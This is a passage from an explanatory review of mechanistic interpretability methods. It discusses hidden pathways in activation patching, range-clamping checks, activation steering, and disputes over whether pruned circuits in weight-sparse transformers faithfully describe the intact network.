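GPT-2's own mechanism was therefore enough for most of these successes, and the unpenalized search had found something easier. Under the restricted search, the penalty reduced the number of successes, but 92% to 100% of the rest were still pathway-dominated, since a penalty can steer the search toward a genuine direction only if one is available.

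It is unclear whether the penalty helps against in-range pathways, because unrestricted DAS never relied on one in these runs, even without the penalty.

### Unmodified models

The benchmark shows what happens when a hidden pathway exists, but it doesn't measure how often one arises naturally. To look for natural cases, Liu and Chen applied range clamping to unmodified models and counted successes with HPC above 1, meaning that out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical natural margin. Their tests included the Mary-and-John task for every model except Pythia-1.4B.

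In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successes met this criterion for any standard method on any task. The standard methods were full patching, mean-difference patching, DAS, and DAS mixed with random directions. Qwen had no such cases in the same comparison.

Restricted DAS gave a different result in Qwen, where 49 of its 154 successes (32%) on the agreement task had HPC above 1 when the search excluded only the single most variable direction and the original DAS direction. Excluding four of the most variable directions gave 47 of 155 (30%). On the gender task, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes across three tasks had HPC above 1 when the search excluded one direction. A restricted search can therefore succeed because the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

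All the Qwen cases occurred at the final token in layer 20 and involved ordinarily active neurons pushed outside their range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because there is no planted pathway to switch off. They report that these patches lie 2.5 to 7 times further from natural activations than full patches. That comparison is weak evidence, because a full patch inserts an activation the model really produced.

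The candidates also have larger margins than full patches, which suggests a more ordinary explanation, that the learned patches overdrive the model's own mechanism. Suppose the natural margin is 2, a learned patch raises it to 7, and clamping the neurons brings it back to 2. HPC would be 2.5, well above the threshold, even though the clamped model still gives the same answer with a normal margin. Checking how many of the 49 answers change back after clamping would distinguish such cases from those where the answer depends on out-of-range activity. Later components may also compensate for the clamping, which would distort the measured loss.

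The low rates in the other models mean little without a test of how many wrong-mechanism successes the threshold catches. Liu and Chen therefore applied it to models with planted pathways, where these successes are known. It caught 80% to 94% of those in the visible families, depending on the model and task, but at most 2.6% of those with in-range pathways. On GPT-2's agreement task, it caught just 1.5% of the in-range cases. Range clamping ranked these cases well, with an AUC of 0.94, because they usually scored higher than genuine successes, but their scores were almost always below the threshold of 1.

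The near-zero rates are good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks rarely depend on neurons leaving their usual range, but they provide almost no evidence about unnatural combinations of ordinary values.

### How closely planted pathways resemble natural ones

Liu and Chen chose how strongly the planted pathways act, so the share of DAS successes that use them does not estimate the share in ordinary models. A natural pathway might have a much weaker effect, and DAS would then be less likely to select it. Wu and colleagues consider the evidence for such pathways in pretrained models weak, and the low rates in unmodified models are consistent with that view.

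But the check could miss the best-known example. In the name-order experiment by Makelov and colleagues, the unnatural activity occurs in the patched MLP layer, which then sends a signal that the name-mover heads ordinarily read. HPC clamps only MLP neurons after the intervention, and only at the final token. If those neurons stay within their usual ranges, clamping them won't reveal how the signal arose.

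Tanyel and Ayvaz found effects in unmodified models that whole-activation patching does not produce. These effects ran mostly through attention. Site-level distance may not help detect them either. A patch along one direction changes an activation by no more than the full difference between two natural activations, so it can activate such a pathway without an unusually large edit.

Large edits can also succeed where the natural activation doesn't. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied steering, which adds a vector to an activation to change a model's behavior. They gave Qwen examples of changing verbs from present to past tense, and Llama examples of translating English into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then tried to restore the right answer by changing the final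 token's activation at one layer.

| Edit | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector at full strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Steering vector scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The percentages are relative to the effect of inserting the correct prompt's activations at that layer and every later one. At full strength, the steering vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering at that strength doesn't recreate the natural activation at the edited site. This doesn't mean it uses a hidden pathway, because the model may normally hold the task information at other positions or build it in later layers.

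Shih and colleagues also tested whether later computation uses an edited value as the hypothesis predicts. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track a state through a sequence of moves and write down each intermediate state. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. They edited the model's internal representation of this bit without changing the written token. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for control edits of the same rank. When they changed the next move, the model's prediction changed accordingly.

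A patch that only pushes the model toward one answer would fail this last test, even if every neuron stayed within its usual range. A steering vector in the same model produced the intended next state on 64% of new examples in one version, but at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the directions that the successful edit used. The test of changing the next move requires a known rule for what should happen to the edited value, and the tense and translation tasks don't provide such a rule.

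## Circuits in weight-sparse transformers and the dispute over their faithfulness

Researchers can train a model whose own mechanism is simple enough to read, rather than plant a known mechanism in an ordinary model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Some of the resulting circuits are small enough to draw in full. But the researchers found and tested these circuits by mean-ablating everything else, and a critique published in early 2026 argues that circuits found this way can misdescribe the intact network.

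### Sparse training and learned masks

Gao and colleagues trained the models, which resemble GPT-2, on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually lowered the fraction of nonzero weights, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

They then wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. To find a circuit for a task, they gave every node an on/off switch. A node here is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a node off fixes it at its average over the training data, at every token position. Gradient descent sets the switches to minimize

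task loss + c · (number of nodes kept)

where c sets the price of a node. An on/off switch has no useful slope, so the algorithm uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place. Gao and colleagues then adjusted the number of nodes until the circuit just reached a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. They also fitted a scale and an offset to the pruned model's logits, a step they aren't sure is principled.

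### A circuit that closes strings

The circuit for matching quotes has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quote, and another is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. The query at the final token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type. This raises the score of the matching closing quote.

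Suppose the attention score is 5 for the opening quote and 0 for each of nine other tokens. The opening quote then gets about 94% of the attention. If the type neuron is +2 for a double quote and −2 for a single one, the head writes about +1.9 or −1.9.

Gao and colleagues checked that the query is close to constant by fixing it at one value across all the training data. This raised the model's loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero.

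On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues also ran the opposite test, ablating only the circuit, and task performance collapsed. They conclude that the circuits are sufficient and necessary.

### The case for mean ablation

In an appendix, Gao and colleagues answer the three objections that Redwood Research raised against mean ablation when it introduced causal scrubbing. They argue that unnatural values can distort a circuit's score only if the circuit depends on the ablated nodes. If it does, they expect the unnatural values to hurt performance much more often than they help. Pruning would then have to keep extra nodes, so the circuits would look larger than they are.

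They give a similar answer to the objection that mean ablation affects performance unpredictably. This noise should make circuits larger on average, so it is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. The last objection is that mean ablation removes variation the model relies on. They say the necessity test makes this less likely to be a major problem but doesn't rule it out.

They also prefer mean ablation to patching between paired prompts. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Patching leaves the name intact, so it misses the part of the circuit that copies the name forward. Mean ablation removes the name and exposes that part.

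They acknowledge that resampling the removed nodes would be a stricter test. In early experiments, circuits had much more trouble passing this test.

### Does leaving the distribution usually hurt?

A transformer circuit almost inevitably depends on the nodes outside it, because normalization divides every contribution by the size of the whole residual stream. The defense of the circuits' faithfulness therefore relies on the expectation that unnatural states usually hurt performance.

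In several earlier cases, ablation raised a circuit's score. Under mean ablation, two automatically found circuits for the Mary-and-John task scored above 1, the full model's level. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) notes that its own circuits can also score above 1 when the neurons outside them, on balance, suppress the right answer. "S2 hacking" raised a circuit's score by cutting off a signal from all but one token position. That shortcut can't arise in the weight-sparse circuits, because Gao and colleagues keep or remove each node at every position at once.

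These cases don't show that ablation helps more often than it hurts, but a search can favor helpful ablations even if they are rare. If removing a node hurts performance 95% of the time and helps 5% of the time, then 500 removals would help in a network with 10,000 nodes, and an algorithm that minimizes task loss will tend to find them.

The necessity test offers limited protection against this, because ablating an essential node would ruin the intact model's performance even if the node had a different function in the pruned model. Necessity also varies between circuits. *Sparse Transformer* extracted circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts, most of them in the style of children's stories. The circuits had an average faithfulness of 1.01, and ablating them cut the correct token's probability to a median of 12% of its original value. For some prompts, a small circuit reproduced the prediction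 but ablating it left much of the token's probability intact, which the paper attributes to redundant pathways.

### Pruning finds a circuit for a nonsense task

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori tested the pruning method on two-layer models trained on simple stories. He mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones. The difference was clear on two pronoun tasks. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the reduction was smaller.

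Drori then invented a task that no language model should be able to do. After a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods," the right answer was "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with more than 95% accuracy. The ordinary version, with "she" and "he" as the answers, needed about 10 nodes. He finds the difference somewhat reassuring, but the existence of any such circuit is a problem for the method.

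Suppose, for example, that on female names one node adds 5 to the score for "when" and another subtracts 5. The two cancel, so the intact model doesn't favor "when". If pruning keeps the first node but removes the second, the pruned model strongly favors "when", even though the first node and its weights are unchanged from the intact model.

### The pruned network computes differently

In the circuit for the ordinary pronoun task, all the information about the name passes through one attention head. In the intact model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned model has no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still gives the right answer because the remaining value nodes activate strongly on names and hardly at all on other words, but it leaves out how the intact model finds the name.

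Pruning also changed the roles of individual nodes. In a circuit for a simplified version of the Mary-and-John task, one node was negative on female names after pruning, but positive on male names in the intact model. Another node carried the gender of the first name to the final token in the pruned model, but in the intact model its value at that token didn't depend on the first name. A third node detected questions only after pruning.

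To see whether such differences affect behavior, Drori used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". All the sentences used for pruning contained one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender, which is the right rule, or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender.

The intact model was right on 89% of these sentences and on 81% of sentences where both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori repeated the pruning from 100 random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these circuits gave the right answer a probability near zero when the genders matched, as expected under the second rule, so the same procedure had produced circuits that follow opposite rules from the same model.

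This is his strongest result because the circuits wrongly predict how the model behaves on new inputs, whereas a difference in a node's activation might be harmless.

Drori used zero ablation for these experiments, having found that it usually gave much smaller circuits, so his critique doesn't directly refute the defense of mean ablation. In hindsight, he says, mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for the simple pronoun task. He also limits his conclusion to the pruning algorithm and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising.

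A commenter under the post, apparently one of the OpenAI researchers, welcomes the work and says the evidence that nodes and attention patterns change is "very crisp". The commenter is surprised by the result for zero ablation, since "our experiments" had generally shown the opposite, but doesn't dispute the main finding.

### Why freezing normalization changes the circuit

Pruning also makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and enlarges whatever is left. Suppose ten nodes each write 1 in favor of the right answer and the divisor is 20. Their total after normalization is 0.5. A circuit with two of these nodes writes 2, but if pruning has lowered the divisor to 4, the total is again 0.5. With the divisor frozen at 20, the total would be 0.1, and the circuit would need more nodes.

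When Drori froze every divisor at its value in the intact model, the circuits became much larger at the same loss. He considers freezing the right choice in principle, but it didn't reliably make the circuits more faithful. Freezing improved predictions on sentences with two names of the same gender in the larger model but made them worse in a smaller one. He notes that the settings chosen for each model may explain part of this difference.

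Freezing the divisor also wouldn't remove all rescaling from the original method, because the scale that Gao and colleagues fit to the final logits can compensate for a weak signal in much the same way.

### Letting an adversary choose what to ablate

A commenter who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler parts, suggested another remedy: let an adversary choose which outside nodes to remove to make the circuit fail. Standard pruning removes every outside node at once, so the circuit it finds may work only under that one combination of removals. In the example with the word "when", the adversary would leave the node that subtracts 5, and the false preference would disappear. The adversary could also leave enough outside nodes to restore the normal divisor, so the commenter sees no need to freeze normalization.

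Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tried this on a dense language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents, about 10,000 of which were in use across the model. Each subcomponent outside a circuit gets a mask between 0, which removes it, and 1, which leaves it intact. Stochastic ablation draws the masks at random, as in Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey's *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). Adversarial ablation adjusts them by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible.

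In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers searched twice for a circuit for this prediction, once by removing everything outside the circuit and once with random and adversarial masks.

| Treatment of the outside parts | Circuit found by full removal (6 parts) | Circuit found with an adversary (150 parts) |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
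| Random masks | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial masks | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six parts form a plausible explanation, in which some carry the femaleness of "princess" forward and the others respond to the verb. But the circuit is far more confident than the model, and it fails when the adversary can restore competing parts. Random masks didn't reveal the problem, and a 14-part circuit found with them also failed the adversarial test.

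Another prompt shows how removing everything outside a circuit can hide a part's importance. The model has to close an angle bracket, and removing certain layer-1 attention parts from the intact model lowered the probability of the right token from 0.547 to 0.015. When everything outside the circuit was also absent, removing the same parts left the probability near 1. Under adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021. Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects a large share of published methods for finding circuits.

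### Why the adversary needs limits

An unrestricted adversary can also break a good circuit. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant parts make random contributions to a score, half of them 0.01 and half −0.01. These contributions cancel out, but an adversary that removes only the positive ones lowers the score by 5. The commenter's group therefore makes the adversary choose one set of masks for a whole batch of inputs. Random contributions have different signs on different inputs, so masks that do great damage on one input will do less on the others. This restriction helps little when a researcher prunes for a single prompt.

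The result also depends on how long the adversary searches. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the output of their decomposed model moved from the original model's. The distance was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Zeroing every weight matrix gives a distance of about 67. The princess test used only four steps. Bushnaq and colleagues have not settled how much robustness a faithful explanation needs, but they suggest requiring robustness to the ablations that researchers might realistically perform.

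Adversarial ablation is a stricter test of sufficiency, but passing it doesn't show that the intact network uses the circuit. In the toy network with a primary and a backup, a circuit made up of the backup alone passes easily, although the intact network never uses it. Whatever mask the adversary gives the primary, the output stays between 1.6 and 2, because the backup makes up most of any loss. A failure can also be ambiguous, since leaving one of two canceling parts in place creates a state that ordinary inputs may never produce.

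### From sparse models to dense ones

The best evidence for one of the OpenAI circuits comes from running the model on unusual text. In the task of closing a nested list, an attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. If the model works this way, a longer list should dilute the signal. For example, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.04 over 50. Gao and colleagues found that the unpruned model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also made it close a flat list as if it were nested. No activations were replaced in these runs, so ablation can't have caused the errors.

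Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This suggests they may average in a similar way, although a different mechanism could also fail on long lists.

To connect sparse models more closely to dense ones, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with "bridges", which translate activations between a sparse model and a dense one at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quote to the one for a single quote, then carried the change over to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. But these experiments also intervene on the dense model's activations, so they could succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

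Drori's misleading circuits came from sparse models, so sparse training doesn't remove the off-distribution problem. It does give researchers fewer connections to check and makes it easier to see when a node has changed its role. Using a sparse model to explain a dense one requires evidence that the two work alike, and the bridge experiments used for this bring back the off-distribution problem. Researchers can't avoid this by replacing dense models with sparse ones, because Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for the same ability.
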